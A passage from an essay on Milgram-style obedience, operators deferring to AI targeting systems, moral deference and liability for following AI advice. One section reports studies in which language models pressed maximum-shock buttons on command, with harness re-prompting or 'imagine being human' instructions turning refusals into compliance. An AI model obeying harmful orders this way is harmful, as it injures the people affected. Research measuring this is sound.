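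Milgram's experimenter couldn't punish anyone, and Milgram expected a general to have far more power over people. We therefore can't use the obedience rates in his experiments to estimate how many soldiers would obey. The rates are more useful for identifying which changes in a situation make refusal easier.

### The 150-volt point

No ethics board would approve Milgram's full procedure today, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protests and asks to be released. In the matching version of Milgram's experiment, 79% of those who went past this point continued to 450 volts, so Burger could estimate how many of his 70 participants would have done the same.

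Burger screened out people who might react badly and told the rest several times that they could leave and keep the money. Even so, 70% were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that could be chance. If 79% of that 70% had gone on to the end, the full obedience rate would have been about 55%.

The 150-volt point may matter because the learner withdraws his consent there by asking to stop. Until then, the teacher can tell himself that both of them volunteered. Someone who ignores the request finds it harder to stop later, because the next shock is only 15 volts stronger and stopping would mean admitting that he should have stopped already. But the 79% figure doesn't prove that passing 150 volts makes anyone more likely to continue. The people who ignore the first request may be those who would have ignored every other request.

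Burger's study also casts some doubt on whether seeing a peer refuse makes people less obedient. Participants who watched someone else refuse obeyed about as often as those who saw no refusal. However, they saw only one person refuse, whereas Milgram's participants saw two. Burger also measured only whether people were willing to go past 150 volts, while Milgram measured whether they reached 450, so if the example took time to influence people, the effect would have shown up only in Milgram's results.

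### Agents or willing followers?

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. They still care about doing well, but by the authority's standards, and they no longer feel responsible for what the authority has them do. A man he calls Fred Prozi partly fits this description. At 180 volts, Prozi protested that he wasn't going to kill the learner and asked who would take responsibility if something happened. The experimenter said that he would. Prozi continued, asked again at around 375 volts, got the same answer and went on to the highest shock.

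*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), by Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, tested whether people feel less responsible for actions they take on orders. Volunteers gave each other real, mildly painful shocks or took small sums of money from each other, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and the volunteers estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they act voluntarily. The volunteers judged the delay to be longer when they had acted on orders, which suggests that the action felt less like their own. The perceived delay is an indirect measure of responsibility, though, and people who feel less responsible in this sense might still refuse an order.

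A 2011 study by Burger, Girgis and Manning provides better evidence that responsibility matters. According to Uzelac and Yang, it found that a sense of personal responsibility was important in people's decisions to resist, whereas concern for the victim made people reluctant but didn't necessarily make them stop. Prozi was very concerned about the learner, but this made no difference to how many shocks he gave.

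Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam reject Milgram's idea that participants entered an "agentic state" in which they stopped feeling responsible for the learner. Their alternative, "engaged followership", is that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in his scientific aims. Many participants tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer as they read out the choices, which suggests they still felt responsible for him.

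Reicher and Haslam also argue that only the fourth of the experimenter's prods was a direct order, and that nobody continued after hearing it (Robbins, *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*). Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, refused at 210 volts. When the experimenter told her that she had no other choice, she replied that they were there of their own free will. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only people who had resisted the first three prods heard the fourth, and they were already the most determined to stop. In a more convincing later experiment by Haslam, Reicher and Birney, appeals to the value of the science were associated with people continuing an unpleasant task, while prods that they took as orders were not.

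Milgram's own participants rarely talked like enthusiasts for science. The British Psychological Society reports that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews recorded straight after the sessions and found little evidence of engaged followership, the idea that participants obeyed because they believed in the research. Most participants said they had doubted that anyone was being seriously harmed. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports that Kaposi and Sumeghy examined 136 recordings of the sessions themselves. Even participants who gave every shock often broke the rules of the memory test, for example by reading out questions while the learner was still shouting. Those questions had no scientific use, but someone could believe in the research and still rush through it because he wanted a horrible task to be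 over.

Different people probably obeyed for different reasons. Prozi wanted someone else to be responsible. Bruno Batta, a welder who forced the learner's hand onto the plate, told the experimenter at the end how honoured he was to have helped. An officer who wants to stop someone like Batta from obeying has to convince him that the task isn't worth doing. Telling him that he is personally responsible might not be enough.

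### Did people believe the shocks were real?

If participants guessed that the learner was acting, the experiments are much weaker evidence about obedience. Milgram reported that nobody in the first version suspected the shock machine was fake, and that participants rated the last shocks, on average, 13.4 out of 14 for painfulness. Historians who have worked in his archive trust his account less. Haslam and colleagues mention "troubling discrepancies" between how he described his methods and how his staff applied them.

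*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes a reanalysis which found that many people gave the shocks because they saw through the cover story, and that those who believed it tended to be more defiant. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (Scientific American). In their own reanalysis, participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the cover story, and the obedient and the defiant reported very similar levels of belief. Niemi, Machery and Doris also ask why people would have been so distressed by shocks they knew were fake.

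Both sides rely largely on what participants said afterwards. A participant who went up to 450 volts has a good reason to claim that he never quite believed the shocks were real, and perhaps to convince himself of it, so researchers can't use the interviews to separate real doubts from excuses. If the sceptics are right, though, the obedience rate among people who fully believed in the shocks was lower than 65%.

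Later researchers have avoided the problem. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a method with real shocks and no cover story, so participants know what they are doing to the other person. The shocks have to be mild enough to be ethical, so the method gives up the extreme harm that made Milgram's results famous. Niemi and colleagues also count 20 replications around the world, including one that didn't require participants to believe in an electric shock, in which people obeyed instructions to torment job applicants until the applicants failed a test.

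### When a machine gives the orders

Most experiments with a machine in authority have asked people to do something boring rather than harmful. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, by Cormier, Newman and colleagues, either a 27-year-old man in a lab coat or a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice asked people to rename hundreds of image files by hand. Anyone who tried to quit heard prods modelled on Milgram's. The researchers write in *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that they had expected people to ignore the robot, but 46% kept going for it, compared with 86% for the man, according to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*.

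*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this with other robots. About half of the participants continued after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers couldn't detect any effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suspected that its perceived status mattered more. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), a Polish experiment, found a smaller gap in obedience, with 63% for the robot and 75% for the human, though people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

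Participants who gave in to a robot in these experiments lost only their own time. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people would follow a rule that cost them money. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed "Stop" and kept the rest. A rule told them to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost $1.20 of a possible $2. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and brought no punishment. When participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, and when they read that another user of the survey site had chosen it, 63.9% did.

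Most people apparently follow a pointless rule on a screen, whoever wrote it. In earlier experiments with the same coins, about 58% of people followed the rule when the experimenter had set it. The human in the comparison with ChatGPT was an anonymous stranger with no authority, so the comparison doesn't show that people see ChatGPT as an authority.

Only one of these experiments involved apparent harm to another person. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a robot or a professor told people to shock someone in the next room. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of 20 people in each group pressed all ten shock buttons.

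| Experiment | Task | Harm to others | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files | No | 46% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Tedious work | No | 63% | 75% |
| Suri and colleagues | Waiting while losing money | No | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving electric shocks | Apparent | 90% | 90% |

With 20 people in each group, the real rates for the robot and the professor could easily differ by fifteen points. The experiment also stopped at the tenth button, 150 volts, where Milgram's learner first asked to be released, so nobody had to ignore that request on a robot's orders. Human experimenters get about the same result at this stage. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 people went to 150 volts in the standard version.

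A more basic difficulty is that participants in these experiments may have been obeying the scientists rather than the robot, since every robot was in a laboratory that scientists had invited the participant to visit. In an early example, Milgram's version with recorded instructions, a machine delivered the orders but everybody knew they came from the experimenter. Similarly, if a general has ordered units to follow military software, an operator who gives in to it may be thinking mainly of the general.

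### Obeying and being persuaded

Operators also follow a machine because they think it is right. This is persuasion rather than obedience, in which someone acts despite thinking the act may be wrong. The article *Authority* applies a related distinction by the Polish philosopher Józef Bocheński to Milgram's experiment. A person has epistemic authority over others if they believe what he tells them because he knows more, as with a doctor. He has deontic authority if they do what he tells them because of his position, as with a boss. Milgram's experimenter had some of both kinds. He gave instructions, but he also assured teachers that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, which he would presumably know as a scientist at Yale.

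Suppose a sergeant fires at a building that the system scored at 0.94. He is obeying if he believes the building is a school, but deferring to the system's judgment if he believes, because the system is usually right, that it is a headquarters. Holbrook's participants mostly deferred, since they changed their minds about what they had seen and not just about whether to fire.

Machines can also change what people think is right. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The later shift can't be obedience, because the chatbot was no longer pressing them. Participants didn't notice that it was trying to persuade them and found it no more convincing than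 a control chatbot that had no effect on their ratings.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some joined a video call with six actors posing as participants, four of whom answered each dilemma before the real participant did. Others first heard answers from a robotic voice they took for an AI. The answers went against what most people in a control group had chosen. The voice influenced participants about as much as the actors did when it gave a sentence or two of reasoning, but less when it gave only answers. Participants answered aloud, so some may have gone along without changing their minds. But they felt much the same pressure to agree with the voice whether or not it gave reasons, so the reasons probably had their extra effect by persuading people. An operator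 who objects to bombing sleeping conscripts could likewise be persuaded by a well-written paragraph about military necessity.

These problems need different remedies. An operator who obeys against her own judgment needs a way to stop without defying her superior alone, such as a colleague who also objects or a second officer with the authority to halt the strike. Seeing the victims more clearly may also help. She doesn't need better information about the target; Prozi already knew that something had happened to the learner.

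None of this does much for an operator who believes the system, because telling him he is free to refuse doesn't help if he sees no reason to. He needs evidence that doesn't come from the system, such as a recent photograph of the site, and a record of how often its recommendations turn out to be wrong. His superiors may also find him harder to spot than an operator who has doubts. Most of Milgram's participants visibly sweated, argued or asked questions, but a person who believes that a school is a barracks has no reason to hesitate.

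A remedy for obedience can make misplaced trust in the system worse. Milgram's results suggest that operators would find it easier to refuse a commander who gave orders by telephone, but an operator alone with a screen also has fewer people around who might know that a targeted building is a school. Showing operators the system's excellent record could correct unreasonable distrust of its facts, but it could also give a superior another argument against someone who objects on moral grounds.

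A second analyst who works from separate evidence and can stop the strike could help with both problems. An operator who trusts the system would get information the system lacked, and one who obeys reluctantly would have an authority on her side. An analyst who can only advise might correct the trusting operator's beliefs, but the reluctant operator would still face the same order.

### Could machines do the refusing?

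Grimal and Pollard's proposal to let machines refuse human orders would work only if machines resist authority better than people do, and two recent studies give reasons for doubt. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put eleven language models in the teacher's role with twelve shock buttons. The models pressed the last button in 800 of 2,640 runs, or 30%. In the setup closest to Milgram's, they pressed it in 65 of 330 runs, and three models accounted for 63 of those. Kimi K2.5 never pressed it in any setup. When a model refused in the wrong format, the software discarded the answer and asked again, which could turn a refusal into compliance. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes a test in which AI agents, including versions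 of ChatGPT and Gemini, went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. The agents later rated the stronger shocks as less moral. However, when a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, so the 79% overstates how often the agents would have obeyed without that instruction. A machine whose job is to refuse would also be a subordinate, and Burton reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that AI agents in lower-status roles complied with harmful requests more often than those in higher-status ones. Since models differ so much, a military could choose one that refuses reliably in tests. It would also have to make sure that the surrounding software treats every refusal as a refusal, and that the model doesn't block lawful strikes whenever somebody describes them in alarming terms.

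## Can a reliable forecast settle a moral question?

An operator may follow a system because a superior tells her to or because she believes it. Simpson adds a moral reason. He thinks a commander has a duty to follow a system that gets better results than her own judgment. That duty would make many refusals wrong, even when they come from conscience.

### Simpson's case for compliance

His argument runs roughly as follows:

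1. A good system will sometimes recommend what looks like a mistake and be right. By AlphaGo's own estimate, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37.
2. A commander can't judge such a recommendation on its merits, because it conflicts with the principles she would use to judge it. All she has to go on is the system's general reliability.
3. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who developed, bought and approved the system.
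4. Her job is to achieve the campaign's objectives with as little risk as possible to her troops and to civilians. She may not trade that for "softer" values, such as having an explanation.
5. So if her military knows that following the system achieves this better, she has a duty to follow it, once she has confirmed that the conditions suit it.

Simpson concludes that blame also shifts, mainly to those who approved and regulate the system, though there may be no blame at all if the risk was worth taking. A commander who uses the system as instructed is not to blame if things go badly and earns no praise if they go well. Assigning blame this way is at least fairer than blaming whoever operates the weapon. Simpson imagines an operator who has to hold down a button while a ship's defences engage 1,000 targets in five seconds. She can't have judged any of those shots, so he thinks holding her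 liable for them would be exploitative.

The first premise is plausible. In simulated dogfights, an AI beat human pilots 5–0 and strongly favoured head-on gunshots, which are so dangerous that pilots are not allowed to try them in training.

The second is weaker. In one of Simpson's examples, a system recommends sending a tank into a town, where infantry can easily destroy it. The system may have calculated that there are hardly any enemy infantry there. The commander may be unable to judge the tactic, but she can ask a drone crew whether they see any infantry. Simpson replies that the system's assumptions may be hidden from her, but that is a reason to build systems that show their assumptions.

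The condition that her military *knows* the system does better is also hard to meet. Simpson notes that nobody can find out, even afterwards, how the rejected plan would have gone. Researchers on bail and child protection partly got around this problem by comparing thousands of cases, but few wars provide thousands of comparable decisions. Simpson also says that exercises can't fully replace experience, because the real enemy isn't in them. By his own standard, the duty may apply to few systems for now.

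His fourth premise relies on consent. A patient may turn down a better treatment for one she understands, because the risk is hers. Soldiers gave up that choice when they enlisted, but civilians who live near a target never enlisted. Simpson sets a limit to protect them, at least for autonomous weapons. Such weapons must pose less risk to non-combatants than an army without them would, and as little as the technology allows. This rules out protecting soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk, but it doesn't rule out deliberately killing a few civilians to lower the total risk to civilians.

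### Shooting ten hostages to end a siege

Suppose an armed group has surrounded a town and cut off its food. Government troops hold ten relatives of the group's leaders, and an AI system recommends shooting the relatives. The system forecasts a 0.94 probability that the group will then withdraw. If the siege continues, 200 townspeople will die. Assume that the system is perfectly calibrated and that the siege will certainly continue if the troops do nothing.

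According to the forecast, the expected number of deaths is 22 if the commander has the hostages shot (the ten hostages plus 6% of 200) and 200 if she doesn't.

It doesn't tell her how to weigh those deaths. If she counts them all equally, the threshold formula favours shooting the hostages even if the chance of success is only 6%. But she may think that deliberately killing a captive is worse than failing to prevent a death, and the threshold rises with the weight she gives it:

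| One deliberate killing counts as | Shooting comes out better if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 1 death | 5% |
| 10 deaths | 50% |
| 19 deaths | 95% |
| 20 deaths or more | Never |

With a forecast of 0.94, the answer changes when the weight reaches about nineteen. More data about sieges might raise the forecast to 0.99, but it can't establish whether the right weight is one or nineteen.

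She may also believe that shooting captives is forbidden whatever the results, which is different from giving their lives a high weight. A commander who counts each killing as twenty deaths would refuse to shoot ten hostages to save 200 people but would shoot them to save 300, while one who thinks it forbidden would refuse in both cases.

The law now forbids shooting hostages, but in 1948 the judges in Rendulic's case held that an occupying army could do so as a last resort, under strict conditions. The Geneva Conventions banned hostage-taking the following year. That change had nothing to do with better forecasts of whether shooting hostages works.

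A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would say that good enough results can justify any act, so the question is settled by a forecast and a judgment of how much each result matters. But that is itself a moral view, and a system's record of accurate predictions is no evidence for it. Forecasts matter more to people who think a moral rule can have exceptions than to people who think it is absolute. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill captives might make an exception to prevent a catastrophe, and would then want to know whether 200 people or 200,000 were going to die.

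Some objections that sound moral depend on a forecast. The commander who spared the sleeping conscripts was sure that none of them would fight again. If a reliable system predicted that they would be shelling a village by noon, she ought to reconsider. She can check whether her objection depends on the forecast by imagining that the forecast is certain and asking herself whether she would still refuse.

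### Who may set the cost of each mistake?

Somebody has to decide how much weight each outcome gets, and it may be whoever designs the software. DeepMind built AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning and ignore the margin of victory, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. In Go this hardly matters. Suppose a military system considers only the chance of capturing a town. It would rank a plan that has a 90% chance of success and kills 300 civilians above one that has an 89% chance and kills three. Every forecast could be accurate, and the commander might never learn that the ranking ignored civilian deaths. Simpson recognises that the choice of what to optimise matters greatly in real life, but his argument leaves that choice to the people who build and approve the system.

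Engineers know how to put a weight into software, but that doesn't give them a special claim to choose it. Individual operators are also badly placed to choose it because, as Santoro argues, they can't make the trade-off consistently. That leaves political leaders and senior commanders, who at least have to answer for how they fight a war.

The people who decide how to weigh wrong strikes against missed targets have a conflict of interest. They endanger foreign civilians if they give wrong strikes too little weight and their own troops, whose families can vote, if they give them too much. Simpson points out that a surprising plan also almost always shifts risk from some soldiers to others, who may not know about it.

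The law therefore needs to set outer limits on the weights, and leaders should tell operators which weights they have chosen, because operators can't object to weights they don't know about. If Dorsey is right that proportionality is not a number, leaders can't settle whether the harm from a particular strike is excessive by choosing a weight in advance, though the weight can help them decide which recommendations are worth an operator's attention. Leaders also can't use their power to choose weights to lift prohibitions. For example, a general may decide that missing a target is worse this week than last week, but may not allow troops to shoot hostages.

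### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Simpson's commander lets the system's judgment replace her own, much as Joseph Raz thinks an order should replace a soldier's. Raz's theory of authority explains when that can be reasonable. *The Problem of Authority* asks why anyone should subject their will to another person's. On Raz's "service conception", authorities exist to serve the people under them. He thinks you should normally follow an authority if you will act better on the reasons you already have by following it than by relying on your own judgment.

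Replacing your own judgment with another's makes sense because reweighing the reasons yourself brings your own errors back in. But the reviewer in the earlier example did better by using her own judgment. A smaller share of her decisions were correct, but a wrong strike was so much worse than a missed target that the result was still better. A system can therefore be more accurate than its operator and still fail Raz's test.

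Raz's theory applies to authorities that issue directives, not to software that only recommends. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers a version for advice, on which the output of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace the user's own reasons for belief. He rejects it, partly because AI systems are opaque and often give no sign when they fail, and prefers to treat the output as one reason among others. The commander did this when she combined the score of 0.94 with the bicycles outside. Lange admits that this is demanding in practice. The commander, for example, needed to know whether the score already reflected the bicycles.

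Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's condition that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Something like that condition still seems right for an operator, who has little reason to defer to a system if she can't find out how it performed in tests. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, denies that Raz's test establishes authority at all. That is persuasive for software, because a system that is better at finding headquarters has no right to a commander's obedience, although she may owe it to the people her decision affects to use the best advice available.

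Even a good authority makes mistakes, and an authority would be useless if people had to check every directive before following it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of adding up about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a little. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. Raz argues that people could disregard clearly mistaken directives and still benefit from the authority, since they could spot those mistakes without redoing its work. He does not say whether such directives are binding.

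Refusing only clear errors suits an operator who can recognise only obvious ones. She can refuse a recommendation to bomb coordinates in the open sea without giving up the benefits of the system. But a recommendation isn't clearly wrong just because it is surprising. By that standard she would also reject AlphaGo's move 37, which broke with convention but not with the rules of Go. If AlphaGo had tried to put a stone on an occupied point, anyone who knew the rules could have said that it was wrong, however many games it had won.

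A clear mistake can be trivial, like a misspelt street name. The false label on the school in Minab was a great mistake but not a clear one, since nobody could have caught it without redoing part of the work. The recommendation to shoot hostages is both a clear mistake and a great one. The commander can see what is wrong with the recommendation without redoing the forecast, because her objection stands even if the forecast is right.

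### Taking moral advice from a machine

Future systems may offer moral advice as well as forecasts. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to accept moral advice even from people. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. It seems fine for her to take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but odd for her to conclude that eating meat is wrong just because the friend says so.

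The philosopher Sarah McGrath treats this oddity as a "datum" that moral theories have to explain. It puzzles anyone who thinks there are moral facts, since we readily accept an expert's word on other facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that we are suspicious of moral deference because the other person usually seems no better placed to judge than we are.

Hills's own explanation is that morality requires understanding as well as true beliefs. A person who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and recognise the same wrong in a new case. A soldier who spares a prisoner only because an app recommended it does the right thing, but on Hills's view his act lacks moral worth, because he didn't respond to the reasons that made it right.

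Others defend moral deference:

- Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why.
- Paulina Sliwa argues that some of the standard examples seem odd only because they involve people who don't know basic moral truths. Their ignorance is troubling, but there is nothing wrong with curing it by listening to someone else.
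- David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that we have a duty to minimise our risk of doing wrong, so we sometimes have to defer to a moral expert.

Defenders of moral deference have the better case when lives are at stake. A prisoner has little reason to care whether the soldier who spares him understands why. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, thinks deferring shows or creates a flaw in a person's character, but he accepts that even normal people should defer when time is short and the consequences of inaction are dire. An operator can't dismiss moral advice just because it isn't her own view. If a system warns her that the men on her screen are surrendering and that it would be wrong to fire, she should take the warning seriously.

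But Enoch's argument requires a moral expert, and it is hard to tell whether a machine is one. By inspecting the site of a strike, a team can learn whether the building was a headquarters, but not whether hitting it justified nine civilian deaths. To check an adviser's moral record, you already need to know the moral answers. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can recognise other experts in it.

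Howell replies that you can test an adviser on questions you can judge and then trust it on others. For example, an operator could check that a system rules out shooting prisoners. That is worth doing, but a system that gets the easy cases right may still be wrong about the hard ones.

Howell also separates different kinds of deference, which he finds increasingly troubling. Relying on someone else's knowledge of the facts seems unproblematic, as when an operator trusts a system about who is in a building. It is somewhat worse to let someone else apply your own values for you. A believer in both honesty and honouring parents does this when he asks a priest whether to tell them a comforting lie, and an operator does it when she lets a system apply weights that her army has openly chosen. Taking on a new value because somebody else holds it is the most troubling, and an operator does this if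 a system persuades her that hostages are legitimate targets.

Experiments suggest that people don't base their trust in an AI's moral advice on the AI's record. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested responses to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 when someone online will pay $300. In one experiment, 490 people first saw an AI give either useful advice or nonsense, such as suggesting interpretive dance for a group project with lazy teammates. They then read its advice on a dilemma they had already answered. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI's earlier performance made no detectable difference. In another experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

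These were low-stakes questions, but the results are awkward for Simpson. His commander is supposed to follow a system because it is generally reliable, and these participants seem to have almost completely ignored general reliability.

Operators don't always defer to AI, though. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked whether they would shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and these could be right or wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' answers, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. An operator who can see only a roof and a score has less evidence of their own to rely on.

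Over time, operators who always defer may lose the ability to judge for themselves. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach US Army officers, draw on Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* to argue that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, so relying on even accurate advice can erode it. They also say that a commander who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence. The argument is reasonable, but they don't measure whether officers who use AI get worse at moral judgment.

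### When the person who refuses is wrong

Defenders of compliance can fairly point out that conscience is unreliable, especially under propaganda like that in Finta's Hungary. Refusals can also kill people, for example if the spared conscripts do shell the village. And software can apply a moral limit more consistently than an officer twenty hours into a battle. According to *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people prefer AI to humans for enforcing moral rules, partly because they think it has no ulterior motives.

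The point about consistency is a good argument for putting limits into software, but a weaker one for taking the veto away from people. Suppose that ten of 1,000 recommended strikes would hit people who are surrendering. The software blocks nine of them, and a tired operator would recognise six of the ten. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop a strike, adding the operator's veto reduces the expected number that get through from 1 to 0.4. If she also wrongly refuses 2% of the other 990 strikes, she makes about 20 wrong refusals, or 33 for each additional forbidden strike she prevents. An army might reasonably find that too many, but it could give her more rest or better pictures, or have someone review her refusals quickly.

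That calculation is about who should have a veto in general. It gives an operator no reason to fire once she can see that the men have their hands up. Consistency also makes a badly written limit more harmful. If the designers forgot that soldiers can surrender to a drone, every unit will make the same mistake until somebody, quite possibly an operator, notices.

The objection that conscience is fallible is harder to answer, because there is no equivalent of a calibration test for moral refusals. An operator can still explain her reasons to someone who doesn't share her background, and check whether she would apply the same principle if her own side's civilians were in the building. These checks might expose a prejudice, but they wouldn't prove her right. It counts in her favour that a wrongful refusal to strike is usually easier to correct than a wrongful killing.

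By refusing to shoot the hostages, the commander accepts an expected 178 more deaths, and she can't defend herself by doubting the forecast. She has to argue that the armed group is responsible for starving the town, while she would be responsible for shooting the captives. That argument doesn't fully answer the objection that more people will die, and a consequentialist won't accept it. Her refusal leaves 200 people in danger, so she still has a duty to look for other ways to help them, such as dropping food or negotiating safe passage. The system may have compared shooting the hostages only with doing nothing.

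## Who is blamed when an operator turns out to be wrong?

The commander who refuses to shoot the hostages may have to explain her decision to the superiors who wanted the siege to end. An operator may also have to explain rejecting a strike because the data seemed inadequate, or approving one that hit a school. Simpson would excuse a commander who followed a good system as instructed, but disciplinary boards, courts and juries don't have to apply his rule.

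### Four outcomes

An operator can follow or refuse a recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong. The table gives the usual consequences in armed forces and hospitals when the dispute is about the facts.

| The operator | Discipline | Criminal law | Civil liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right recommendation | None | None, if the act was lawful | None |
| Followed a wrong one | Possible reprimand or loss of post, mainly for breaking procedure | An honest mistake of fact usually excuses a soldier | A patient can sue; victims of a wartime strike usually can't |
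| Refused a right one | Possible reprimand or poor appraisal | Disobedience, if a superior had ordered compliance; possibly dereliction of duty, if not | A patient can sue |
| Refused a wrong one | Usually none, but little reward | Disobedience is still possible if the order was lawful | None, because there is no injury |

Under the reasonable commander standard, an order to strike a supposed headquarters can be lawful even if the building turns out to be a school. A sergeant who refused the order on a hunch might therefore technically be guilty of disobedience, even though the hunch was right, but few prosecutors would want to bring that case.

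Stanislav Petrov's experience is probably more typical. He recalled that his superiors praised him for reporting the false missile alarm, then reprimanded him for not filling in the log during it. He thought a reward would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system.

American operators who strike the wrong target rarely face trial. In October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people, with penalties such as reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted nobody. It disciplined no one for a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

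The navy did not punish anyone in the Vincennes crew for shooting down the Iranian airliner, and later gave the captain a medal for his time in command. Victims' families sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims arising from combat. Four years later, the government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran.

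### Which way the incentives point

The threshold formula can also describe an operator's private incentives. Let F be the punishment she expects for following wrong advice and R the punishment she expects for refusing right advice. If she cared only about her career, she would follow any recommendation whose probability of being right was above F/(F + R). If the punishments were equal, she would approve any strike that was more likely to be right than wrong. But if a wrong strike is twenty times as bad as a missed target, the threshold should be 0.952. To give her that threshold, her superiors would have to punish a wrong strike twenty times as heavily as a wrong refusal.

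They would also have to find out about the wrong strikes. Suppose the punishments are equal, but the military discovers only one wrong strike in five and learns of every mistaken refusal. Her threshold then drops to 1/6, so she would approve a strike with only a 17% chance of being right. If her commander never learns which refusals were justified and so punishes them all, following the system is always safer for her.

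Most operators also care about not killing children, which pushes them toward overriding the system. But a superior who judges them by results will see that most overrides of an accurate system are mistaken, and may conclude that operators who override it often are bad at their jobs.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) measured some of this pressure directly in medicine. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or 4,500 milligrams. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

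Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, whom they surveyed in 2023 and 2024. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of losing a lawsuit:

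| The doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| The non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| The standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| The non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

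(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

In a 2020 experiment, following the AI's advice raised participants' rating of how reasonable a doctor was by 1.22 points, whichever dose he gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Participants therefore rated a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice as slightly more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against its advice. Legal scholars had expected the opposite, because malpractice law traditionally protects doctors who do what other doctors do.

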